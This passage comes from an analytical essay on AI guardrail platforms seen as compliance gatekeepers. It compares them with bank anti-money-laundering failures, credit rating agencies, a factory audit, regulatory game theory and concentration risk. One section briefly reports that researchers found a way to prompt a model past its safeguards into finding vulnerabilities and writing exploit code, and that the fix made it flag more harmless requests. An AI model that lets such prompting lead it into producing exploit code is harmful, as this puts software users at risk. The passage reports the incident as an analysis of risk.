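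TD produced a lot of this kind of evidence. FinCEN found that TD repeatedly cited its wire-transfer scenarios to at least one regulator as examples of Zelle monitoring, without describing the thresholds. The bank also recorded in internal reviews that the system covered clearing house payments, although it covered only the international ones, which were a small part of the total. TD had never tested which types of transaction its software was screening.

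It also produced regular reports on the customers who used the most cash. In 2020, during the pandemic, these reports showed a supposed clothing company moving between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, and an analyst highlighted it. The head of the programme commented only to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged a man associated with the company over his part in an illegal money-transfer business.

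American authorities were still finding large failures in 2026. In October the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. The bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the law and had failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* explains that the $1.2 billion total includes a $750 million penalty that another agency announced. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that regulators also fined American Express $350 million over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over roughly a decade.

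According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), every American bank's compliance programme needs independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers, in addition to policies and controls. Bank of America's violations therefore cover much more than software. But a regulator can learn more by counting late reports than by asking whether the bank has a monitoring system. In *$125M UBS Fine Signals US Regulatory Shift*, Wirtz (2026) interprets another of the year's penalties as a sign that American regulators are moving towards judging compliance by its outcomes.

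### Does the software catch anything?

Enforcement cases overrepresent failures because banks whose compliance software works don't get penalty notices. Some of the better evidence that the software is useful comes from firms that had to rerun old transactions through it.

After Coinbase Inc. repaired its five scenarios, it rescreened the 30.4 million transactions and found suspicious activity that the faulty version had missed. The Central Bank of Ireland reports that the system flagged 184,790 transactions for further review and that Coinbase Europe eventually filed 2,708 suspicious transaction reports. Some had possible links to ransomware, drugs or child sexual abuse material.

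It also created a lot of work. There were about 68 flagged transactions for every report, though one report can cover several transactions. The reports covered transactions worth just over €13 million, out of €176 billion that the firm had failed to screen properly. The review began nine months after the rescreening finished and lasted until March 2025. By then some of the reports concerned transactions nearly four years old, which would have made them much less useful to the police.

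Metro's second screening produced less, leading to 153 new reports and 43 notices closing customers' accounts, according to the FCA. The bank had already filed 1,403 reports about customers in the same group, so the extra screening added only about 11%. This may mean that Metro's staff and its partly working software had caught most of what the full system could detect, though not necessarily most of the laundering.

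TD's experience suggests that better software can make a staffing problem worse. In tests, its replacement system covered more than twice as much money each month as the old one, and the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff to handle the results.

The EBA reports that the remaining risk at banks has been falling, thanks to better supervision and more effective systems and controls. Two European supervisory authorities thought the risk of terrorist financing had decreased, partly because of better monitoring systems. These are expert impressions, and they do not separate the effect of the software from other changes.

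A bank also has no complete list of the laundering that passed through it, so it cannot calculate a detection rate like the ones researchers have measured for guardrails. The rescreening exercises do support the more modest claim that working software finds some crimes a bank would otherwise miss. That is a good reason to have the software, since nobody could read 30 million transactions by hand.

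### Where the comparison with AI holds

The lender is in much the same position as TD was in 2008. It is about to switch on ready-made rules that the supplier wrote without knowing the lender's products. If it keeps Foundry's default filter, it will have a working control, but almost nothing the filter does will concern loans, and the software won't warn the staff about this.

The platform can also produce the same reassuring paperwork. If a dashboard shows 4,000 blocked messages, the filter could be catching abuse or refusing borrowers who need help, but an examiner who is new to AI might accept the number as evidence of safety. A low number is just as ambiguous, as it was with TD's Zelle rule.

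The lender's knowledge of its own loans improves the checks only if someone has the time and authority to add it. The European survey suggests that many financial firms still lack such people, even after years of practice.

### Where it breaks

Some of the differences favour the AI platform. Metro's software checked a copy of the bank's records, so a mistake in copying left payments unchecked while they went through as normal. On an AI platform, a message usually has to pass through the guardrail to reach the model. There are exceptions. Foundry, for example, lets requests through when its filter is down and does not scan some kinds of tool call. But a gap the size of Metro's should be easier to avoid.

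The lender can also find out whether an answer was wrong more often than a bank can find out whether a transaction was criminal. Even after years of review, the Central Bank of Ireland could not say whether any of the transactions in Coinbase Europe's reports had resulted in a criminal offence. If the assistant tells a borrower that skipping a payment won't affect her credit record, the lender can look up whether that is true. Its staff could write a hundred wrong answers about loans in a few days, run them through the filter and count how many get through.

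The platform has less time to check an alert than a bank does. A bank's investigator can phone the café owner, and the bank generally has 30 days to file a report. A guardrail has to act within the time a borrower will wait for a chat reply, so a person can usually review its decision only afterwards. False alarms at the bank mostly take up staff time, and the customer may never know about them, whereas the borrower gets a refusal each time the lender's guardrail raises one.

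A bigger difference is that money laundering rules are fairly settled. American law gives banks dollar thresholds, deadlines, a definition of suspicious activity and a list of what a compliance programme must contain. Banks still failed to comply, but everyone could agree afterwards that they had failed. No definition of a harmful reply from an AI model is as settled. The lender can base one on credit law, which at least forbids misleading customers. A company that runs a chatbot for lonely people has much less law to draw on, so it is more likely to accept whatever categories the platform offers.

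Banks also need a licence, and American ones must name a person responsible for compliance. Many businesses that deploy AI have neither. The lender is licensed, but only to lend, and an examiner reviewing its loan book may not think to ask what its assistant has been telling people.

A federal agency examined TD regularly, and the law required independent testing of its controls, yet the gaps in its monitoring lasted for more than a decade. This suggests that occasional inspections may not keep AI deployers honest. Still, TD's executives began to act only after one of the bank's regulators had learned about the gaps. They had seen at least four presentations between August 2023 and February 2024 that showed how much the old system was missing, and had done nothing to reduce the risk. A deployer outside a supervised industry has no examiner who might learn of such gaps.

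## Does a platform have reason to be strict?

TD Bank's managers left gaps in their monitoring partly because closing them would have cost money. A platform's owner also wants to keep costs down, and it doesn't want to lose customers. How strict its checks are will depend a lot on how much strict checks would hurt its business and how much a failure would, and both vary with the kind of harm.

### What a platform gains and loses

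A platform earns most of its money when customers use models, usually by charging for the amount of text in and out, so blocking a conversation costs it a little income. Even if every flag in the earlier example ended a conversation, the platform would lose only about 1% of its usage at the middle setting and 3% at the strict one.

Losing the customer would cost the platform more. A lender whose borrowers keep complaining about refusals could move to a rival with looser filters. It will rarely need to, because both Bedrock and Foundry let deployers loosen most of the filters themselves. This suits the platform's owner, which can keep both cautious and careless customers without deciding how strict a lender should be.

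Some platform owners, such as Google, also sell the models they check. If Google's filter often flagged Google's own models, customers would have a reason to choose another company's. But Google's engineers could use those flags to fix the model, which an outside filter company could not do.

Fear of scandal gives platforms a reason to be strict. The owners of the biggest platforms sell businesses many products besides AI, so a loss of trust could be very expensive. But a scandal hurts the platform only if people blame it, and a borrower using a lender's AI assistant sees only the lender's name. If the assistant gives her a false answer about missed payments, newspapers will write about the lender. If it produces child abuse images, reporters will also ask who made the model and which platform ran it.

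A platform has the most reason to be strict about harms that would embarrass anyone connected with them. Foundry's four default filters cover harms of this kind, but they may be the defaults simply because nearly every customer wants them, while only lenders need a filter for loans.

### A reputation worth more than one client

Legal scholars use "gatekeeper" for an outsider who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an auditor who will not sign false accounts. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for wrongs they neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Some scholars thought little legal intervention might be needed, because gatekeepers already have a good reason to be honest.

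*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews this argument, which owes most to the American law professors Reinier Kraakman and John Coffee. A gatekeeper gains less from misconduct than its client does and has more to lose. It builds a reputation by serving many clients, who pay for its work because they trust its name. Helping one client cheat would put the income from all the others at risk.

Suppose the lender brings the platform $40,000 of profit a year and will leave unless the platform relaxes a check that the lender cannot change itself. Suppose also that a scandal traced to the platform would cost it $100 million. On these invented figures, the platform should refuse if relaxing the check would raise the chance of such a scandal over the year by more than 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. For a big bank that brings in $40 million, it should refuse only if the chance would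 rise by more than 40 percentage points. A purely self-interested platform would therefore be strict with the lender but relax almost any check for the bank.

The calculation also changes if people often fail to trace scandals to the platform. If they trace only one in ten, relaxing the lender's check is worth it unless doing so raises the chance of a scandal by more than 0.4 percentage points. At that rate of tracing, no increase in risk would justify refusing the bank.

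Langenbucher lists other ways the reputational argument can fail. Clients and investors may never find out that a gatekeeper did a bad job. The gatekeeper may earn more from selling the same client other services, as audit firms did with consulting. Its staff may have different interests from the firm. For example, a salesperson who wins the big bank's business this year may have left by the time anything goes wrong. Reputation can also count for less in a boom, when buyers are in a hurry and few of them ask hard questions.

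Most of these apply to AI platforms. The lender's own storage holds the records of what Bedrock's filters did, so other customers cannot compare results. Platforms mainly sell computing power and models, and filters are a sideline, much as audits could become a sideline to consulting. Businesses are also adopting AI quickly. A platform has one advantage over an auditor because it can block a harmful reply itself rather than threaten to resign. But gatekeepers are most powerful when clients legally need their approval, and the lender does not need a platform's approval to talk to its borrowers.

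### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it. In the years before 2008, they gave top ratings to many bonds that banks had built out of home loans, and those bonds lost much of their value when homeowners stopped paying. This happened even though the agencies seem to be the ideal case for the theory, since a rating is worthless unless investors believe it.

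Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the rating agencies were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated, which gave them an incentive to rate generously. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could also try another. Investors relied on the ratings but did not pay for them, just as the borrower does not pay for the lender's filter.

The rules that relied on credit ratings weakened the agencies' incentives further. An investor that needed a highly rated bond to satisfy a rule needed the rating even if it doubted the agency's work, so an agency could lose some credibility without losing customers. Something similar could happen to AI platforms if a credit authority accepted a default filter as proof of compliance. Lenders would then buy the filter to prove compliance, and the platform would have less reason to improve it.

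The crisis is not a clean test of the theory, because the agencies may also have made honest mistakes. Many people with nothing to gain from generous ratings also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. But the biggest agencies survived and still dominate the market, which suggests that a reputation can be harder to lose than the theory assumes. After the crisis, the United States and the EU tightened supervision of the agencies and added rules on conflicts of interest, as Langenbucher describes, rather than leave the problem to reputation.

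### The factory in Karachi

In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. DW's *Pakistan sentences 2 men to death over garment factory fire* reports that locked doors had trapped workers inside.

RINA had subcontracted the audit to a local firm, RI&CA, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a human rights group that works with the victims' families. The certificate carried RINA's name, but the people who did the checking had much less of a reputation to protect. Equal Times' *New report rips the mask off CSR industry* recounts a further allegation, that RINA had supervised RI&CA for two years by phone and at meetings outside Pakistan.

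According to Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018), critics allege that the audit missed an illegally built floor, a fire alarm that did not work and blocked escape routes, while the audit report described several safe exits and enough firefighting equipment. RINA replied that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit, which it says took place two months before the fire, and that photographs suggest conditions had changed since. Escape routes could have become blocked in two months, but an illegal floor, if the critics are right about it, is less likely to have been added in that time. Outsiders could not easily check whether conditions had changed, because RINA declined to release the audit report while investigations continued.

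It is still unclear how the fire started. A Pakistani court sentenced two men to death over it, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). Nukta's *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death* reports that the judges found prosecutors had not proved their case beyond reasonable doubt. Whatever the cause, a safety audit should have checked whether people could get out.

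ECCHR blames the way the auditing market works. Factory owners or the brands they supply usually hire the auditors, and many brands will not buy from a factory without a certificate. An owner who wants the certificate without paying to make the building safe has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Competition for this business pushes auditors to keep their standards and costs low. ECCHR is a campaigning organisation and was a party to the dispute with RINA, but an economist with no stake in the case would probably expect much the same from this market.

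The consequences for RINA were mild, at least in the proceedings that campaigners brought in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that the proposed settlement included $400,000 for those affected, or less than $1,600 for each person who died. RINA refused to sign it, and the Italian officials in charge could only recommend a "humanitarian gesture", which, the OECD notes, would not be an admission of liability. In a response to the recommendations, RINA rejected any liability and declined to apologise, but said it would arrange scholarships for Pakistani schoolchildren. It is unclear whether RINA lost many clients because of the scandal.

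Unlike a factory owner, the lender usually wants its filter to work, because a borrower who gets a wrong answer may complain or sue. But some errors make the lender money, such as the polite offer of three extra weeks that left a borrower paying more interest. The lender has little reason to ask for a filter that would catch such errors.

Getting a lenient check is also much easier on an AI platform. A factory owner has to find another auditor and pay for another audit, while the lender's staff can lower a threshold in seconds and keep the same well-known supplier. They could set nearly every content category on Bedrock to its weakest level and still truthfully tell an examiner that they use Amazon's guardrails.

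### A rule that makes the product less safe

An authority might respond by requiring the lender to reach a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how such a rule could make things worse. In its model, a general provider, G, builds an AI system, and a specialist, D, adapts it for a particular use. Here G could be a platform that supplies an AI model and its safety checks, and D could be the lender.

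G moves first and brings the system's safety from zero to a level β<sub>0</sub>. D then raises it to a final level β<sub>1</sub>, or leaves it where it is. Revenue is r for each unit of final safety, and G gets a share δ of it. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a constant, c<sub>0</sub> for G and c<sub>1</sub> for D. Their payoffs are:

U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

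U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose r is 2, the players split revenue equally (δ = 0.5), and both cost constants are 1. Each player then receives 1 in revenue for every unit of final safety, no matter who added it, and pays the square of its own contribution.

With no rules, D adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than it brings in. If D adds x, its cost is x<sup>2</sup>, which rises at a rate of 2x, so D stops when 2x = 1, at x = 0.5. G knows that D will add 0.5 whatever G does, so G makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each player earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

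Suppose a regulator now requires D alone to deliver safety of at least 0.9, a level the product already exceeds. G can then contribute nothing and count on D to reach 0.9 by itself. D's payoff would fall to 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than the zero it would get by leaving the market. G would earn 0.9 without investing, instead of 0.75. So G stops investing, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

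If the regulator also requires G to contribute at least 0.5, G can no longer do this. D again adds 0.5, and safety returns to 1.0.

| Rule | G adds | D adds | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| D must reach 0.9, G must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D must reach 1.2, G must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

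With these numbers, a minimum that applies to D alone lowers safety if it is above 0.75 and below 1.0. At 0.75 or less, G earns at least as much by investing as before, so nothing changes. A minimum just above 0.75 is the worst, because safety then falls to that level.

The last row of the table shows why companies might welcome a rule. Both players earn more at a safety level of 1.2 than with no rules, but a promise alone would not get them there. Once G had contributed 0.6, D would earn 0.85 by adding 0.5, compared with 0.84 by adding the promised 0.6. G would then earn 0.74, less than with no deal, so G would not agree in the first place. A rule that binds both players solves this problem. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies publicly ask for regulation.

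All of this is theory, and nobody has measured the effect in a real market. The researchers prove that some minimum on D alone will backfire whenever the two players share revenue and have costs of this form. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the players invest in performance as well as safety, and again found cases of backfiring. The model assumes that a single number can describe safety, that everyone knows everyone else's costs, and that companies always obey the rule or leave the market.

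It also assumes that safer products earn more. This is doubtful for the lender, since some unsafe replies bring in extra interest. A cloud company with thousands of customers would be unlikely to weaken its filters for all of them because one country made a rule for lenders. But it might well decide not to build a loan filter if it knew that lenders would have to build their own.

### A model in which the rule works

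*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain, in which one provider serves several competing firms. In its model, requiring a minimum level of safety from the firms never reduces the provider's investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simple cost formula and to its not representing competition and bargaining directly.

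The order of events probably matters as well. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the players agree how to split revenue before anyone invests, so G gains nothing by saving D money. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If a rule forces the firms to be safer, the work the provider has already done saves them money, and it can charge for some of that saving. For the lender, a platform's reason to be strict therefore depends largely on whether it can charge more for better checks. A platform that sells its guardrails separately can do so, while one that includes a basic filter in the price of the model has less to gain from improving it.

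Even in Tsoy's more hopeful model, the provider may invest too little in safety. All the firms benefit when it makes the AI safer, and together they would be willing to pay for more. But each firm negotiates separately, and the provider collects only part of what its work is worth to them. The provider also invests less if it charges by use, as cloud platforms mostly do, than if it charges a flat subscription, because usage charges raise the firms' costs and reduce what the provider can collect.

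Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified advice, which is close to the lender's problem. Tsoy also assumes that the firms, not the provider, suffer when an accident happens, which matches what the borrower sees on her screen.

Requiring more of the platform directly could make it too strict. Williams and colleagues warn that if the law holds model developers responsible for what their customers do, developers may forbid customers to modify their models. A platform in the same position might block every question about debt, because it would bear the blame for a bad answer and get almost none of the benefit of a good one. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article about large companies that police other businesses for regulators, presents such arrangements as promising but warns that bad design could create "unaccountable authority".

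### Does the lender relax?

The platform might do too little oversight, and the lender might also do less of its own because it believes the platform is watching.

Tsoy's model predicts this. Each firm has a total level of safety that is worth paying for, and it buys only what the platform has not already supplied. If the lender wants ten units, it adds six when the platform provides four and none when the platform provides ten. The total never falls, so in this model relaxing does no harm and avoids paying for the same work twice.

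That conclusion depends on whether the two kinds of work are interchangeable. Tsoy allows the provider's work to be less useful to a firm than the firm's own, but enough of it can still replace everything the firm would have done. In practice, a filter for hate and violence, however strict, won't catch a wrong answer about missed payments. If the lender bought a filter and stopped reading a sample of conversations, borrowers would be less protected from bad advice, even though the filter would protect them better from abuse.

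The lender also has to know how much protection it is getting. A lender that thought the platform supplied ten units when it supplied four would add none of its own, and its borrowers would end up with four. Lenders can easily make this mistake when the manuals don't give error rates.

There is little evidence on whether deployers of AI relax in this way. The closest evidence comes from other industries. The European supervisors who worried about "unthinking" use of compliance tools gave an opinion and did not measure what firms would have done without the tools. An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* claims that the certificate left the owners of the Karachi factory and its main customer, the German retailer KiK, with no incentive to improve safety. The certificate was only weeks old at the time of the fire, so it can't explain how the factory became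 dangerous, though it may have removed one of the last reasons to make it safer.

### Do platforms shape the rules to suit their products?

A platform's owner can also try to influence what an authority counts as strict, which could cost less than improving its filters. The capture of regulators by intermediaries described earlier often begins this way. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use safety and privacy technology partly for this purpose, citing several examples from companies' own letters and submissions.

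In 2021 Google commented on a draft of the EU's AI Act that set requirements for the data behind AI systems and would have given authorities direct access to that data. Google asked lawmakers to prioritize privacy technologies, such as methods of training a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. It argued that a company using these methods could not show that it met the data requirements or give authorities direct access. The final law contains no explicit exemption for such technologies.

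Google also asked lawmakers to make clear that the Act did not cover open-source software, which it called critically important to innovation. The final Act does exempt AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems and some others. It is hard to know how much Google influenced this exemption, since universities and small software developers also had good reasons to want it.

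Other examples come from model developers. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent", and suggested that officials focus on developing it. In 2024, Anthropic wrote of SB 1047, a proposed Californian safety law, that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a circular argument here, because companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support binding rules. The same companies help pay for research on the tests.

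In the same documents, the companies argue that rules written before the science matures could require the wrong tests, and that the public gains when companies invest in better ones. Google argues that privacy technology protects people's data. These arguments are reasonable, and the weak results of many guardrails support the first. If a 2023 law had required every lender to use a particular filter, it would probably look foolish now. Yew and Judge acknowledge that the technologies may work as intended, but they object that lawmakers who look only at the stated purpose can miss the commercial one.

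None of these examples is about guardrails or activity logs, so they don't show that a platform's owner has written a rule around its own filter. Google's submission comes closest, because in it Google cited a product's design as a reason authorities could not inspect something. A company that offers zero data retention could make the same argument about the lender's assistant, saying truthfully that it cannot show an authority conversations it never kept.

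## What happens when one platform fails many deployers at once?

The lender chose its platform for sensible reasons, and thousands of other deployers probably chose the same one for similar reasons. The result is what financial regulators call concentration risk, the danger of many firms depending on the same few suppliers.

A platform can fail all its deployers at once in three ways. In an outage, the service stops, and nobody's assistant can move a payment. With a shared blind spot, the service runs normally, but its filter misses the same harmful reply at every lender. In a withdrawal, a supplier deliberately changes a rule or removes a model for everyone. Deployers notice an outage within minutes and usually hear about a withdrawal, but a blind spot can last for months because nothing looks wrong.

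### Ten lenders and one filter

Suppose ten lenders each face a 5% chance that their filter will miss a new kind of harm, such as a false claim about missed payments. The expected number of lenders that miss it is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 whether or not they share a filter, but sharing changes how the misses are distributed.

| | One shared filter | Ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of lenders that miss the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
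| Chance that at least one misses it | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that six or more miss it | 5% | About 3 in a million |
| Chance that all ten miss it | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

With independent filters, somebody fails fairly often, but almost never everybody. With a shared filter, failure is rarer and always total.

A borrower with one lender faces a 5% risk whether or not the filter is shared, so she has no reason to care. A credit authority does have a reason, because it can investigate one lender properly but may not have the staff to investigate ten at once. It also becomes harder to notice the failure. If nine filters flag a reply and the tenth lets it through, anyone who compares them can see that the tenth has a problem, but comparing them won't expose a failure that all ten share.

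Attackers make sharing riskier than the table suggests. Someone who finds a way past a shared filter at one lender can use it at the other nine the same day.

### Different filters, same mistakes

The one-in-ten-trillion figure assumes that the filters' mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic. Suppose ten companies each build a filter but train it on the same public examples, and there is a 2% chance that those examples leave out the new harm. If they do, every filter misses it. The chance that all ten filters fail is therefore at least 2%, about 200 billion times the figure for independent filters.

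There is evidence that AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study did not test guardrails, but many guardrails are language models, so a lender that adds another company's filter as a backup probably gets less extra protection than it expects.

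"Algorithmic monoculture" is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms competing for the same job applicants can make worse choices overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would use alone. When firms rank applicants separately, one firm may overlook a good candidate whom another ranks highly. This result depends on firms competing for a limited pool of people, so it does not directly apply to lenders that each filter their own customers' messages.

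*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) addresses the borrower's problem more directly. It examines whether shared components cause the same people to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and finds that training on shared data reliably makes this worse. A borrower whose Polish or hurried typing triggers a false alarm at one lender could try another and get the same refusal from its assistant.

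A single action, such as writing a bit of code, can also produce legal decisions for everyone whose case the software handles, as Morse (2019) points out in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*. Her example is timekeeping software that leaves two 15-minute breaks a day out of paid time, although staff work through them. At $10 an hour and 200 working days a year, each worker loses $1,000 a year. If the mistake affected 10 million workers, they would lose $10 billion a year.

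The numbers are an illustration, but the same thing could easily happen among lenders. If a platform supplied a ready-made rule that treated a payment holiday as harmless to a credit record, every lender that switched it on would give the same answer, right or wrong. Normally each worker or borrower would have to bring a separate claim, but Morse notes that centralisation also lets the government find the mistake once and deal with whoever wrote the code.

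### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. Computers that received it crashed, and many could not restart. The affected customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that percentage suggests because many of the machines belonged to companies that run essential services.

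According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), the company reversed the update after 78 minutes. But the reversal did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff often had to repair them one at a time. About ten days passed before CrowdStrike reported that around 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

According to the review, a bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check updates before release let the bad file pass. Cautious customers could run an older version of the main software, but they still received the faulty file because it was an update to what the software looked for. Deployers on Bedrock are in a similar position, since AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters.

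A faulty guardrail update should be easier to repair, because the filter runs on the platform's computers, where the owner can restore the old version for everyone in one step. But Foundry lets requests through when its filter is down, so an outage could leave thousands of assistants talking to customers with no filter. Few customers would notice the missing filter, unlike the crashed computers, which were obvious to everyone.

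### A flaw that most websites shared

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

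By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). So many deployers can share a flaw without a disaster, at least if defenders find it first.

Outsiders were able to audit PHP because anyone can read its code. A researcher looking for a blind spot in Amazon's or Microsoft's filter can only send it messages and see what happens. Platforms are easier to repair, though, because the owner can update a filter once for all its deployers, while each website's operator or hosting company had to install the PHP fix.

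Fixing a filter, unlike fixing ordinary software, also tends to make it flag more harmless requests. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every customer got the new classifier, which also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

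### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The same discovery led to a withdrawal. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

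The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer and were promised access "as quickly as possible".

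A lender that had built its assistant on Fable 5 would have done nothing wrong, and neither it nor its platform could have prevented this. The damage was probably limited because the model had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Many more businesses would have depended on the model a year after its release.

Switching to another model involves more than changing a name in the settings. The new model might write dates in a different order when it calls the lender's tool. If the lender also used the withdrawn model as a home-made filter, it would lose that filter at the same time, and tests by Waibl and colleagues suggest that the prompt it had tuned might work badly on the replacement.

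Anthropic disputed that the withdrawal was necessary, arguing that a narrow flaw should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own reasoning in comparable detail. Deployers cannot plan for withdrawals if nobody has agreed what justifies one. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate flaws by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easy they are to find.

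### When sharing is safer

A large platform can still be the safer choice. Its owner can afford overnight on-call engineers and spare data centres in several regions, while a lender with a small software team cannot. When one deployer reports a flaw, the owner can fix it for all of them, including those that hadn't noticed it.

Suppose the filter shared by ten lenders has a 1% chance of missing the new harm, while each home-made one has a 5% chance. Sharing lowers the expected number of lenders that miss it from 0.5 to 0.1. But an authority might reasonably think that ten failures at once are worse than ten separate ones. If it thinks they are three times as bad, the shared filter is still better as long as its miss rate is below about 1.7%, a third of the home-made rate. If it thinks they are ten times as bad, the shared filter's miss rate has to be below 0.5%, so at 1% the home-made filters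 are better.

The same reasoning applies to outages. A platform that is down for nine hours a year serves a borrower better than a lender's own server that is down for 88 hours, even if the nine hours affect every lender at the same time. A lender can therefore act entirely in its customers' interests and still add to a risk that only an authority has reason to worry about.

There is little evidence on whether outside suppliers' technology is more reliable in practice than firms' own. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual report under the EU's Dora rules, which attributes a third of financial firms' technology failures to third parties. To tell from this figure whether the suppliers were more reliable, we would also need to know how much of the firms' technology they provided.

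A backup can give a deployer some of the benefits of both. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once so that payments can continue if one fails. That is expensive for a small lender, but the lender could instead keep a phone line staffed by someone who can change a payment date.

### How few suppliers are there?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took a little over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. This figure is only a rough guide to how many deployers share a filter, because a customer may rent computers from Amazon without using Bedrock, or use Bedrock without a guardrail.

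A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms, meaning those that matter most to the business, according to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The figure doesn't measure how many suppliers provide those systems. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the European Central Bank has warned that AI is concentrating the activities of banks and funds among a few American suppliers. The ECB recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium has also discussed provider concentration.

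Counting platforms can understate how many deployers could fail together, because different platforms may offer the same model. Two lenders on different platforms may both run Claude, and a third may depend on it through a software supplier without having a contract with Anthropic. Because of this overlap, the withdrawal of Fable 5 affected customers of all three big clouds.

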